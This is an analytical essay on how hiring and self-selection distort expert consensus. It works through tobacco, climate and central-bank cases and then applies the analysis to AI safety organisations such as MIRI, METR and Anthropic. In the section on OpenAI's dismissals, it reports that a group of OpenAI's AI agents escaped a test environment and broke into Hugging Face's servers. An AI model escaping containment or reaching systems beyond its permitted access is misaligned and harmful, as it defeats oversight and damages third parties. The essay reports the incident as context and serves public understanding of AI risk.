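The best evidence of selection comes from studies that followed the same people over time, such as those of physicians and the wider American workforce. Chinoy and Koenen also found that people sort by more than party label. Registered Republicans whose donations were more conservative worked at companies with a higher share of Republicans, and Democrats whose donations were more liberal worked at companies with a higher share of Democrats. They could measure this for only about 10% of their sample, but it suggests that counting party members can miss some of this sorting.

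The record shows who picked the members of the advisory panels, so selection there does not have to be inferred. In most of the other cases, researchers saw people only after they had joined an institution. Fabo and colleagues write that they have no direct evidence that selection explains the gap between central banks and universities, and Jelveh and colleagues say they lack the data to establish causes among economists.

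A survey taken at one point in time can still provide clues. Lynn asked workplace health scientists whether events such as the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the Love Canal toxic waste scandal had led people to exaggerate the risks of advanced technology. Among industry scientists, 82% said yes, close to the 88% of corporate executives who had agreed in an earlier opinion poll. Government and university scientists were about evenly divided. Since the question went well beyond workplace chemicals, the answers suggest a general outlook that the scientists may have had before they took the job, but years of working alongside executives could also have produced it.

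A gap between the estimates of two employers' researchers also does not show how far either group is from the truth. Fabo and colleagues point out that academics have their own reason to report strong results, because journals prefer them. If this inflates academic estimates of QE's effects, central bank estimates are further from the truth than the gap suggests.

### Thin data and wide gaps

Experts at different ordinary employers tend to disagree most where there is little data. Scientists in industry and government disagreed about safe doses of carcinogens, which no feasible experiment could settle, while toxicologists at all kinds of employer mostly agreed about smoking. Central bank authors reported larger effects than academics in 54 studies of QE, but not in 409 studies of interest rates. Chicago's panel of economists gave fewer opposing answers on questions with a large literature.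 All three comparisons fit the pattern, though each has other possible explanations. QE, for example, was more controversial than interest rate policy as well as newer.

Passive smoking is the clearest exception. The gap between authors with and without tobacco ties is among the largest in the table, although the Surgeon General had concluded in 1986 that passive smoking causes lung cancer. Salt researchers also stayed divided through 269 reports, partly because they disagreed about which measurements to trust.

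Strong evidence persuades people who are open to it, but a sponsor or a cabinet secretary can still find the few who remain unpersuaded. A large gap in views between experts at different institutions is therefore a sign of thin data only if the institutions did not choose those experts for their conclusions.

### Hidden and manufactured agreement

Sorting makes experts' agreement look stronger than it is to someone who consults one institution, and often weaker than it is to someone who counts institutions. Outsiders can therefore make both mistakes about the same profession. American economists, for example, looked nearly unanimous in the averages from the Chicago panel and evenly split in the two minimum wage letters. Which mistake the public makes depends on whom journalists quote and what organisers count, as well as on how experts divide between institutions.

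### Why agreement inside a selected group is weak evidence

Evidence supports a claim only if it would be more probable were the claim true than were it false. The likelihood ratio is the first of these probabilities divided by the second, and it shows how much the evidence should change someone's mind:

odds after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence if the claim is true) / P(evidence if the claim is false)

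Suppose ten experts judge a claim independently, and each has a 70% chance of being right. The chance that all ten endorse the claim is 0.7¹⁰, or about 2.8%, if it is true and 0.3¹⁰, or about 0.0006%, if it is false. The likelihood ratio is about 4,800, so someone who starts at even odds should be nearly certain the claim is true if all ten endorse it.

If an institution admits only people who already endorse the claim, all ten will endorse it whether it is true or false. The probability that they all agree is 100% in both cases, so the ratio is 1. Their agreement should therefore not change an outsider's mind, even if the institution hired a hundred more such people.

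Most institutions are less strict than that. Suppose hiring favours believers so heavily that each member has a 95% chance of endorsing the claim if it is true and a 90% chance if it is false. If ten members all endorse it, the likelihood ratio is (0.95/0.90)¹⁰, or about 1.7. Endorsement by one independent expert from the first example is stronger evidence, with a ratio of 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3.

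Dissent from such a group is more informative than agreement. If nine members endorse the claim and one rejects it, the likelihood ratio is (0.95/0.90)⁹ × (0.05/0.10), or about 0.8. The vote is slight evidence against the claim, because the one dissent, which is twice as likely if the claim is false, outweighs the nine endorsements. The projections by ExxonMobil's researchers carried extra weight for a similar reason, since they did not suit the company.

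An institution can also select papers instead of people. Fabo and colleagues quote an evaluation of World Bank research which found that the bank gave "great prominence" to favourable internal studies and ignored unfavourable ones. They also cite a report in The Economist that senior bank officials blocked a study linking aid payments to deposits in financial havens before its release in 2020. If managers release only welcome results, readers will see complete agreement among an institution's papers even if its researchers disagree.

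### How many independent judgements a group is worth

Experts who were not chosen for their views may still make the same mistakes, because they trained together or rely on the same data. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) showed that a set of dependent sources provides only as much information as a smaller number of independent ones.

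Suppose *n* experts each estimate a quantity, their errors all have the same variance σ², and any two experts' errors have a correlation of ρ. If ρ is 0, one expert's error says nothing about another's. If it is 1, everyone makes the same error. *Decision System Engineering* (2026), which examines how committees evaluate candidates, uses the standard formula for the variance of the experts' average:

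σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*]

The average of *m* independent experts would have a variance of σ²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent judgements:

*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

With 50 experts and an average correlation ρ of 0.2, the effective number of independent experts is 50/10.8, or about 4.6. Adding more experts hardly helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1/ρ, which is 5 here. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) points out this limit in a study of AI systems that grade other systems' answers.

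| Average correlation of errors (ρ) | 10 experts | 50 experts | 1,000 experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 50 | 1,000 |
| 0.05 | 6.9 | 14.5 | 19.6 |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 4.6 | 5.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

Even a correlation of 0.05, which would be hard to notice in practice, makes a thousand experts only as informative as about 20 independent ones. Two small groups with different training can therefore be more informative than one very large group with the same training.

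Correlated errors also make unanimous mistakes much more common. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) simulated 14 advisers who were each right 70% of the time. If their errors were independent, all 14 would be wrong about once in 20 million questions. With a correlation of 0.2 between the underlying variables that determined whether each adviser was right, this happened about once in 2,000 questions.

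### When the formula misleads

Outsiders can rarely measure ρ, because they would need to know the right answers. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured it for nine AI models that graded 1,000 items with known answers. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, which made the nine worth about 2.2 independent judges, and all nine were wrong on 51 items. Nobody has a comparable figure for the experts in the eight cases. How often experts agree is not a sound estimate of ρ, because experts also agree when they are all right. The near unanimity of climatologists, for example, does not show that their errors are correlated.

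The formula also covers only the scatter in experts' errors, not a bias they all share. If every expert overestimates a risk by ten percentage points, their average will too, however many experts there are. *Decision System Engineering* therefore treats shared bias separately.

A single average correlation can be misleading when experts form camps. Suppose 45 experts belong to one camp and five to another, everyone within a camp makes the same error, and the two camps' errors are independent and equally large on average. The average correlation across all pairs is about 0.82, so by the formula the 50 experts are worth 1.2 independent judgements. That is correct for a simple average of all 50, which the larger camp dominates. But averaging each camp first, and then averaging the two results, gives the equivalent of two independent judgements. *Dealing with Expert Bias in Collective Decision-Making*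 (2021) recommends a weighted version of this method for polarised experts. The method works only if the smaller camp is about as competent as the larger one, or if the weights allow for the difference. Otherwise it gives a few poor judges too much influence, as false balance does in news coverage.

Finally, the formula gives too much weight to agreement within a group whose members are there because of their answer. Even if ρ is 1, it counts the group as one independent judgement, whereas the likelihood-ratio argument implies that the group's agreement provides no evidence.

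### Miller's conditions for trusting a consensus

Likelihood ratios and correlations are hard to estimate for real experts. In *When is consensus knowledge based?* (2013), the philosopher Boaz Miller offers signs that an outsider can look for instead. He argues that we should infer knowledge from a consensus only if knowledge is the best explanation for it. A consensus can also come from luck, shared bias, misleading evidence or a decision to present a united front. In 1956, for instance, leading American geneticists wrote a joint report that hid their serious disagreements about safe levels of radiation, partly because they feared that physicists would otherwise take over the subject.

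Miller thinks knowledge is the best explanation when three conditions hold together:

1. Social calibration: the experts mean the same thing by their terms and accept the same basic standards of evidence.
2. Apparent consilience of evidence: several different kinds of evidence seem to support the view, and the group is not ignoring or suppressing evidence against it.
3. Social diversity: the people who agree differ in background, interests and sources of money.

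A diverse group can still be wrong, because unrelated biases sometimes favour the same error. For about 30 years from the mid-1950s, medical scientists agreed that excess stomach acid caused ulcers. A prominent researcher seemed to have refuted the theory that bacteria caused them, accepted physiology suggested that bacteria could not survive in the stomach, and drug companies profited from patented antacids that patients had to keep taking. Miller therefore does not rely on diversity alone. All three conditions are matters of degree, and meeting them makes knowledge likely but not certain.

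Passive smoking is a good first test because Miller uses an imaginary version of it. In Miller's example, every scientist agrees that passive smoking does not cause lung cancer, and several kinds of study support them. Then it turns out that tobacco companies funded all the research, so knowledge is no longer the best explanation for the agreement.

The 31 real reviews by authors with tobacco ties do worse on these conditions. Their authors probably met the first, since they discussed the same diseases and kinds of study as everyone else. They did not meet the second, at least after the Surgeon General set out the contrary evidence in 1986, and they failed the third by definition. That 29 of the 31 agreed is therefore no reason to believe them.

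Only 10 of the 75 reviews by authors without known ties concluded that passive smoking is harmless, compared with 29 of the 31 by authors with ties. If the third condition required agreement from people with every kind of financial interest, a company could disqualify any consensus by paying a few dissenters. Miller can avoid this problem because a consensus may survive some dissent, as the consensus that HIV causes AIDS has. But Miller gives no rule for how much diversity is enough, so an outsider must still judge whether the dissenters have a reason to dissent other than the evidence.

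The agreement among climate scientists that humans are causing global warming does much better. It meets the first condition because the claim is fairly precise. Agreement that warming is "dangerous" would not meet it, because people can mean very different things by the word. On the second condition, Miller's *The Social Epistemology of Consensus and Dissent* describes an argument by the historian Naomi Oreskes, a co-author of the ExxonMobil study, that different kinds of evidence converge on the theory and that its predictions have succeeded.

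The third condition holds only partly. ExxonMobil's scientists reached much the same conclusion as those in universities and government, and this kind of diversity matters most when the concern is financial bias. But Miller also counts political differences as relevant, and most American scientists are Democrats. That is a reason to look for conservative climatologists and ask what they think, but only a weak reason to doubt a conclusion that an oil company's own researchers supported.

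Another philosopher, Jacob Stegenga, disagrees with Miller about the third condition. In Stegenga's view, as Miller describes it, a consensus deserves trust if the experts considered all the available evidence, judged it by several relevant criteria, and followed procedures that limited their freedom to interpret it. Stegenga holds that social diversity helps with the first two, but that too much of it makes the last harder. Miller replies that rigorous methods always leave room for interpretation, and that only people with different assumptions can limit how far interpretation goes. The salt dispute supports Miller on this point, since even systematic reviews, which are supposed to follow strict rules, included largely different studies.

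### When uniformity reflects competence

Experts may also gather in one place because they are better than others at answering the question. Suppose that in a profession of 100 people, 40 are right about a yes-or-no question 90% of the time, while the other 60 guess and split about evenly. On average, 66 of the 100 will give the right answer. An institution that hires ten people purely for competence will usually have about nine who agree with one another.

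An outsider sees a uniform institution in a divided profession, just as they would if it had hired people for their views. But if the ten experts judge independently, a nine-to-one vote now has a likelihood ratio of 9⁸, or about 43 million, compared with 0.8 in the earlier example of an institution that favoured believers. Real experts' errors are correlated, which would make the first figure far smaller, but the strength of the evidence still depends greatly on why the experts were hired, so discounting every uniform group would mean discarding the strongest evidence as well as the weakest.

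In several of the cases, one group may well know more about the question than the other. Labour economists know the research on minimum wages better than finance professors do, central bank economists may understand QE better than academics, and climatologists know more about the climate than the engineers in Alberta. Company toxicologists may also have learned something useful from testing products.

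One way to tell selection for ability from selection for views is to ask whether someone with the opposite view could have met the entry requirements. A doctorate in atmospheric physics does not require an opinion on climate policy, whereas a think tank that publishes climate-sceptical books is unlikely to commission one from someone who disagrees with them. Many institutions lie in between, because the people who judge competence already belong to the field. An article from Columbia Business School about the study of economists' political language suggests that peer reviewers may share the politics of their field. If so, they could judge papers with unwelcome conclusions to be less competent, and selection for ability would gradually become selection for views.

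When the entry requirements don't settle the matter, an outsider can count the group's agreement as little more than one opinion and still take its arguments seriously. For example, a toxicologist's explanation of why high doses give misleading results is worth checking regardless of who pays for the work.

### Checks that worked

Surveys of individuals across employers gave the best picture of actual consensus. Lynn's interviews revealed an overlap between employers that official statements would have hidden, and the Nordic survey measured support for focused protection better than signature totals could. Such surveys need a list of experts that neither side has compiled and a good response rate, which the Nordic one lacked. Repeating questions from earlier polls, as Lynn did, also lets researchers compare experts with other groups.

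Following people who change jobs is the best way to separate selection from influence, but so far researchers have done it only for political affiliation. Few professions are big enough for a study like Chinoy and Koenen's, and no public register records what toxicologists think about thresholds.

Neither method shows who is right, but comparing forecasts with outcomes can. This comparison gave the clearest result in any of the cases, showing that ExxonMobil's temperature projections were about as accurate as those from universities and government. It requires forecasts precise enough to be proved wrong and, for the climate, decades of waiting. It does not work for the effects of QE, which nobody can observe directly.

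Joint work by opponents has the shortest record. Its best result came from the 1989 trial of heart drugs, in which researchers who had taken industry money helped show that the drugs were killing patients. Researchers on different sides of the salt debate got as far as proposing a trial in prisons.

Opponents can also make progress without working together if they share their data. Fabo and colleagues published the figures they took from all 54 studies of QE. Weale and Wieladek used them to reproduce the original summary statistics, apart from one small difference they attributed to rounding. Both sides therefore accept the same numbers, and anyone can look up the few very large estimates they still disagree about.

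## Reading AI safety organisations that disagree about the danger

People who work on AI safety, the effort to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, disagree mainly about the risk of a catastrophe that has never happened. Some work for organisations that campaign to stop the technology, some for organisations that test it, and some for the companies that build it. To decide how worried to be, an outsider has to work out how much of each organisation's position comes from evidence and how much from who chose to join.

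### Positions in late 2026

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small nonprofit in Berkeley, California, wants governments to halt the development of more powerful AI. Its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky puts the probability of an AI catastrophe, known in slang as "p(doom)", at almost 100%, according to *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), which collects such guesses. The same paper lists Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate, and Paul Christiano, who once led a safety team at OpenAI, at about 50%, and Yann LeCun, who like Hinton is a pioneer of modern AI, at 0%.

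Evaluators make narrower claims. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit, tests advanced models and reviews companies' own risk assessments. Its reports mostly cover particular models at particular dates, so they are easier to check than a forecast about humanity's future.

Some people who run AI companies also want to slow AI development. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve AI more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up. Two months earlier, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies had signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research.

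MIRI and Amodei disagree more than they seem to. MIRI wants companies to stop building more powerful systems, while Amodei wants them to continue at a pace that "will still seem fast".

### Five people at MIRI

The clearest evidence that more and less worried safety researchers work in different places comes from a small, old survey. In May 2021 Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, sent two questions to about 117 people working on long-term risks from AI. They worked at MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind, two university research centres or the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, or had recently left OpenAI. He received 44 replies (Bensinger 2021, *“Existential risk from AI” survey results*).

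The first question asked how likely the value of the future was to be "drastically less than it could have been" because humanity had done too little technical AI safety research. The second asked how likely the same loss was because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended. Of the 27 respondents who named an employer, five worked at MIRI.

| | MIRI (5 people) | Other named employers (22 people) | All respondents |
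|---|---|---|---|
| Too little safety research, mean | 70% | 19% | 30% |
| Too little safety research, median | 80% | 10% | 20% |
| AI not doing what was intended, mean | 80% | 28% | 40% |
| AI not doing what was intended, median | 70% | 26% | 30% |

A gap of about 50 percentage points is hard to dismiss, even though one group had only five people, but the questions were not about extinction. One respondent pointed out that the wording could describe a future much better than the present but not as good as it might have been. Many said their numbers were unstable. People who knew that a MIRI employee was running the survey may also have answered differently, or not at all.

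The 17 people who did not name an employer complicate the comparison. Since the overall mean on the first question was 30%, they must have averaged about 33%, well above the 19% among people at named employers other than MIRI. Some of them may have worked at MIRI, or worried people elsewhere may have preferred not to say where they worked.

The survey also cannot show why MIRI's staff were more worried. People who already feared a catastrophe had good reason to apply there, and their colleagues may then have made them more fearful.

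### One set of answers, several averages

A journalist who wanted a single figure for the risk could get very different ones from these answers without anyone changing their mind. If *s* is the share of respondents who work at MIRI, the pooled mean for the first question is:

pooled mean = *s* × 70% + (1 − *s*) × 18.7%

| Share of respondents from MIRI | Pooled mean |
|---|---|
| 0% | 19% |
| 5% | 21% |
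| 15% (MIRI's share of the people Bensinger contacted) | 26% |
| 19% (its share of those who named an employer) | 28% |
| 25% | 32% |
| 50% (one guest from each side on a panel) | 44% |

Raising MIRI's share by ten points raises the mean by about five. There is no single correct share, because it depends on who counts as a safety researcher. Counting every engineer who works on safety at a large company gives a lower figure than counting only people who have written papers about human extinction.

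The median is steadier. With the answers of the 22 people from other employers sorted from lowest to highest, the median falls between the 11th and the 12th. Adding five higher answers moves it only to the 14th.

Even an insider can misjudge the field. In 2017 Bensinger predicted that at least 80% of safety researchers at five organisations would put the chance of a similar outcome above 10%. Only 11 of the 19 relevant respondents (58%) did. Bensinger attributed the gap partly to changes in the field since 2017 and partly to overconfidence in the prediction.

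### Safety researchers compared with other AI researchers

Most people who study AI don't work on safety. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with graduate training or professional experience in machine learning, about 10% of those contacted. Respondents rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Field defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

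| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
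| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

Academics and people in industry gave similar answers, never much more than 0.4 points apart, even though the industry group worked for companies with a stake in AI. Safety researchers differed from both groups by up to 1.7 points. In this survey, answers varied much more with whether people specialised in safety than with whether they worked for a company.

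The safety column, however, probably represents only seven people, since each of its averages is a whole number of sevenths. Most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship programme in Cambridge, which also funded the survey. They may be typical of people who join such programmes, but we can't assume they are typical of safety teams at companies.

Field suggests that many sceptics are simply unfamiliar with the research. Among people who knew the term "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% thought that we could always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. Yet familiarity with another central term correlated only weakly (−0.23) with the belief that the risks are overstated, accounting for about 5% of the variation. Belief may also lead to familiarity, because people who find the danger plausible are more likely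 to read about it, and this would presumably happen whether or not the danger is real.

Field also tried to change people's minds. Each participant read one of four short texts, three of them warnings about advanced technology and one an ordinary news article, and then rated the statements again. Opinions hardly changed, but only 87 people completed this step, about 22 for each text, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect.

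### Three per cent or forty per cent

A much larger survey led by University College London seems to show that researchers are not very worried about extinction. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) analysed 4,260 replies from researchers who had published AI papers. Asked what one thing worried them most, only 3% named existential risk, meaning a catastrophe such as human extinction. More named malicious use (11%), misuse (10%) or misinformation (9%).

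In an earlier survey by the research group AI Impacts, which Field cites, roughly 40% of researchers gave AI a more than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. The two results are compatible, because someone who sees a 10% chance of catastrophe and is certain that AI will spread misinformation may well name misinformation as the main worry. O'Donovan and colleagues also counted separately worries about controlling AI (4%), superintelligent or sentient AI (2%) and human disempowerment (1%). Adding these would raise the total to about 10% at most.

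The people who ran these surveys had their own positions, and tended to ask questions that suited them. O'Donovan and colleagues present the 3% as a corrective to a focus on "long-term, speculative risks", and note that the organisation behind the earlier survey specialises in existential risk. Each headline figure therefore reflects the organisers' interests as well as the opinions of the researchers surveyed.

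Employers made little difference here too. Researchers at companies were somewhat more likely than those at universities to say that the public worries too much about AI. Hype was the main worry of 7% of researchers at companies and 4% of those at universities. Answers differed more by beliefs about AGI, with hype the main worry of 2% of those who thought AGI inevitable and 10% of those who did not.

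The newest of the surveys appeared in March 2026, but the researchers collected the answers in June and July 2024. AI systems have improved so much since then that even these answers may already be out of date.

### Does agreement inside an organisation reflect evidence or hiring?

Agreement among people hired for their views is not evidence for those views. Someone who thinks an AI catastrophe is very unlikely has little reason to join an institute such as MIRI, whose purpose is to prevent one, and someone who thinks building advanced AI is indefensible has just as little reason to join Anthropic. Hiring alone would therefore produce roughly the pessimism found at MIRI and the belief at AI companies that they can build AI safely.

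MIRI's staff were not unanimous in 2021, though. Five people answered, with a median of 80% and a mean of 70%, so at least one must have answered about 55% or less. That answer is more informative about the danger than another 80% would be, because a lower estimate is harder to explain by hiring.

People who change their minds after joining are informative for the same reason. Amodei writes that the events of the past few months convinced him of the need to slow down. But he had warned about AI risks for years, so the policy he favoured changed more than his view of the danger.

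### Do staff believe what their employer says?

The headline of ABC11's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) goes further than the July statement, which staff at many companies signed. The signatories asked for tools that would make it possible to slow down, because society "may need the option to buy time". An employee who opposed any slowdown in 2026 could have signed the statement, so the signatures don't show that staff wanted one.

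The number 1,171 is also hard to interpret without knowing how many employees saw the statement and declined to sign. The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, so signing did not necessarily mean defying an employer. The statement is good evidence that some people at the top of these companies are concerned about automated AI research, but weak evidence of how common that concern is among other employees.

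Comparing a company's public and private documents tests more directly for selective expression. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes two versions of a risk report that Anthropic produced in August 2026. In the public version, the company said that AI had sped up its research by less than a factor of two. In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two and thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that a factor above two was plausible.

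METR, which read both versions, used one of the private indicators to calculate a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public version made the company sound surer than it was. But the gap between the two versions is far smaller than the one between ExxonMobil's climate research and its advertisements, and Anthropic itself gave METR the document that revealed it.

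### Who left, and why

On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026) reports that the three published an open letter a week later and that OpenAI defended the dismissals the next day.

OpenAI and the three researchers it fired give conflicting accounts of the dismissals. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI said that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Korbak said he was told that he was fired for how he had communicated with METR. He said that talking to METR was his job. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate an incident in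 July, when a group of its AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The letter said that Balesni had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. Balesni believes that OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

Both sides could be partly right, since a researcher can break a confidentiality rule for the sake of safety, and a company can enforce a rule more strictly against people who have become inconvenient. To judge the dismissals, an outsider would need to know what the three shared, what the rules said, and whether OpenAI had dismissed other people for similar breaches. Neither side had made this public by the time of these reports.

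The dismissals may matter more for their effect on the staff who remain. The three wrote that their former colleagues had become "afraid to speak". If that is true, silence from OpenAI's safety staff is now weaker evidence that they agree with the company, whether or not the dismissals were justified. But the claim comes from the people who lost their jobs, and only the remaining staff could confirm it.

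A resignation is usually easier to interpret, because the person who leaves can give the reason. Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls For AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes a New York Times report that an Anthropic employee quit over safety concerns days before Amodei's essay appeared. But the essay shows that Amodei was worried too. People who leave may disagree with those who stay more about whether to keep building AI than about how dangerous it is.

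### Outsiders with inside access

An outside evaluator who sees a company's private evidence offers a better test of whether working there shapes people's views of the danger. If the evaluator and the company's staff reach the same conclusion, the employer is less likely to be the reason. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had begun to give METR staff access similar to an employee's.

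METR had already been working at Anthropic since August. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company studying whether AI was speeding up AI development. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power and staff numbers.

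METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true speed-up were near 1.3 times or 3 times. Its main measure, an index of test scores, gave 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4.

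METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration in Anthropic's improvement of its models. If the pace has doubled, Anthropic would be improving its models at about 1.2 times the old rate without AI.

Readers cannot check much of this. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR says that Anthropic could remove any non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said this information could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose the removal and share its broadest conclusions. It added that much of the removed evidence could be interpreted in several ways. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR also lacked unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems and unreleased models.

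### How independent METR has been

METR depends on Anthropic's invitation to evaluate it, but its record gives some reason to think that it has not gone easy on the company. In May 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's February report on the risks of automated research and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). Among other problems, METR thought that a staff survey in the report was too small and badly framed to provide much evidence about the overall risk. Anthropic still gave METR more access later that year.

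In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models the company had on 15 July was low. But METR thought those models might already have crossed a threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR went further and wrote that Anthropic appeared to have crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration.

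The terms of a review matter even if nobody abuses them. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked under an earlier agreement that let Anthropic veto publication. They report that the company removed nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions. But if a company can veto reviews, the public may see only the reviews that the company finds acceptable.

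Prior beliefs do not easily explain METR's estimate. Mowshowitz, a writer who thinks that rapid automation of AI research would probably kill everyone, reports that METR's team had not expected much acceleration. Mowshowitz was not surprised by the result and thinks that the people it surprised had been making a mistake. That may be right, but an outsider learns more from someone who raised their estimate after seeing the data than from someone who expected the result.

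METR and Anthropic agree about the speed of research and the risk from particular models, but their agreement does not extend to the probability of a catastrophe. Two people can accept that progress has doubled and still disagree about whether anyone will be able to control the result.

### How AI safety differs from the other fields

Researchers could eventually check ExxonMobil's temperature projections against measured temperatures, but nobody can check estimates of the risk of an AI catastrophe that way. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that these estimates rest on theoretical arguments and judgement about events that have never occurred, and that there is no standard method for making them. Toxicologists at different employers disagreed most where data were scarce, so we should expect AI safety organisations to disagree widely about the risk.

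Time will settle some of the disagreement if forecasters commit to dates. Suppose one person gives a 95% chance of catastrophe by 2040 and another gives 20%. If no catastrophe has happened by then, the evidence will favour the second forecaster by 16 to 1, because the second gave that outcome a probability of 80% and the first gave it 5%. If the catastrophe is human extinction, nobody will be alive to make the comparison that would favour the first.

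Forecasts over shorter periods are more useful. For *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), METR asked AI experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting contests) how likely AI progress was to triple in speed. Both groups gave higher estimates, with medians of 20.5% and 18%, when they assumed that AI was outperforming human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. They also agreed that they would learn little from success on day-long tasks, since many already expected it. People who agree in advance on what would change their minds can make progress even if they strongly disagree at first.

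The field is also small, so its organisations share people and money. Beth Barnes, who helped distribute Bensinger's survey at OpenAI in 2021, co-wrote METR's October 2026 review of Anthropic. Experience inside a company probably makes people better evaluators, but former colleagues may overlook the same problems.

In a hostile social media post, Bass (2026) alleges that METR's funders depend on a foundation that holds billions of dollars in Anthropic shares, and that METR is therefore "on Anthropic's payroll". The financial figures are Bass's own. METR says it took no payment from Anthropic for the November assessment, although the company supplied free use of its models. METR also lists OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon among the companies that have given it access and free use. Such an indirect interest would not put METR on Anthropic's payroll, but it would be a reason not to count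 METR and other groups with the same funders as fully independent voices.

Many people at AI companies own shares in them, but it is unclear whether this should bias them towards overstating or understating the danger. Tobacco companies gained if people thought smoking was safe, whereas an AI company may either lose or gain from warnings about its product. Public fear may hurt it, but a warning that its product could transform the world may also attract investors, and rules that slow everyone down may suit the company in front. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, raises this objection to Amodei's call for a slowdown, which he made when his company, Anthropic, was leading the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Amodei acknowledges that critics have accused Anthropic of hype and of seeking rules that favour it.

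METR's finding that Anthropic's models are improving twice as fast is similarly ambiguous, because it is a warning about risk but also good publicity for the company. METR's criticism of Anthropic's risk reports is better evidence that METR is independent, because it is hard to see how Anthropic benefits from it.

Researchers have rarely examined the party politics of AI experts, although party politics helped to predict toxicologists' beliefs about safe doses. Field found that AI experts' opinions tended to cluster around two views, one of AI as a tool that people can control and the other of AI as an agent with its own drives that people may be unable to stop. Asking an expert which view seems more accurate, and how soon they expect AGI to arrive, will probably reveal more than asking how they vote.

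### Is the sorting harmless?

There is a good case that sorting by belief helps the field. People who think disaster is nearly certain unless companies stop should campaign for a halt, and people who think engineering can make AI safe should do that engineering, mostly at the companies that build the models. If people choose jobs this way, the field covers several approaches at once. Each side can also criticise the other from its own organisations, whereas a single dominant institution might wear down its dissenters or lose them. The organisations publish their arguments, so specialists can judge those directly instead of counting how many experts hold each view.

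Outsiders mostly judge expert opinion by counting the people or organisations on each side, and sorting can mislead them in both directions. In 2021, the 22 respondents from other named employers gave a median estimate of 10% on the first question. A television debate between a MIRI researcher and someone who dismisses the danger would not have represented them. Counting all the safety organisations instead underrepresents sceptics, because people who think the risk is negligible rarely make a career of preventing it. Surveying all AI researchers avoids that problem but gives most of the weight to people who have never studied the question closely.

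Sorting therefore does little harm to readers who compare the organisations' arguments, but a good deal to those who compare the number or size of the groups. It would do more harm if staff became afraid to disagree in public, because outsiders would then lose their best evidence of the range of opinion inside each organisation.

### Practical rules for journalists and policymakers

1. Ask for a definition and a date along with any probability. "A 20% chance of human extinction by 2050" and "a 20% chance that the future is much worse than it could have been" are different claims.
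2. When reporting a survey, give the median, the range and the number of people from each kind of employer. Check who wrote the questions and when people answered them.
3. Ask experts what they believed before they took their job and what has changed their mind since. Give more weight to conclusions that surprised the person who reached them or that are awkward for their employer.
4. Treat organisations that share funders, former colleagues or data as partly one source. A second opinion is worth most from someone who has none of these in common with the first.
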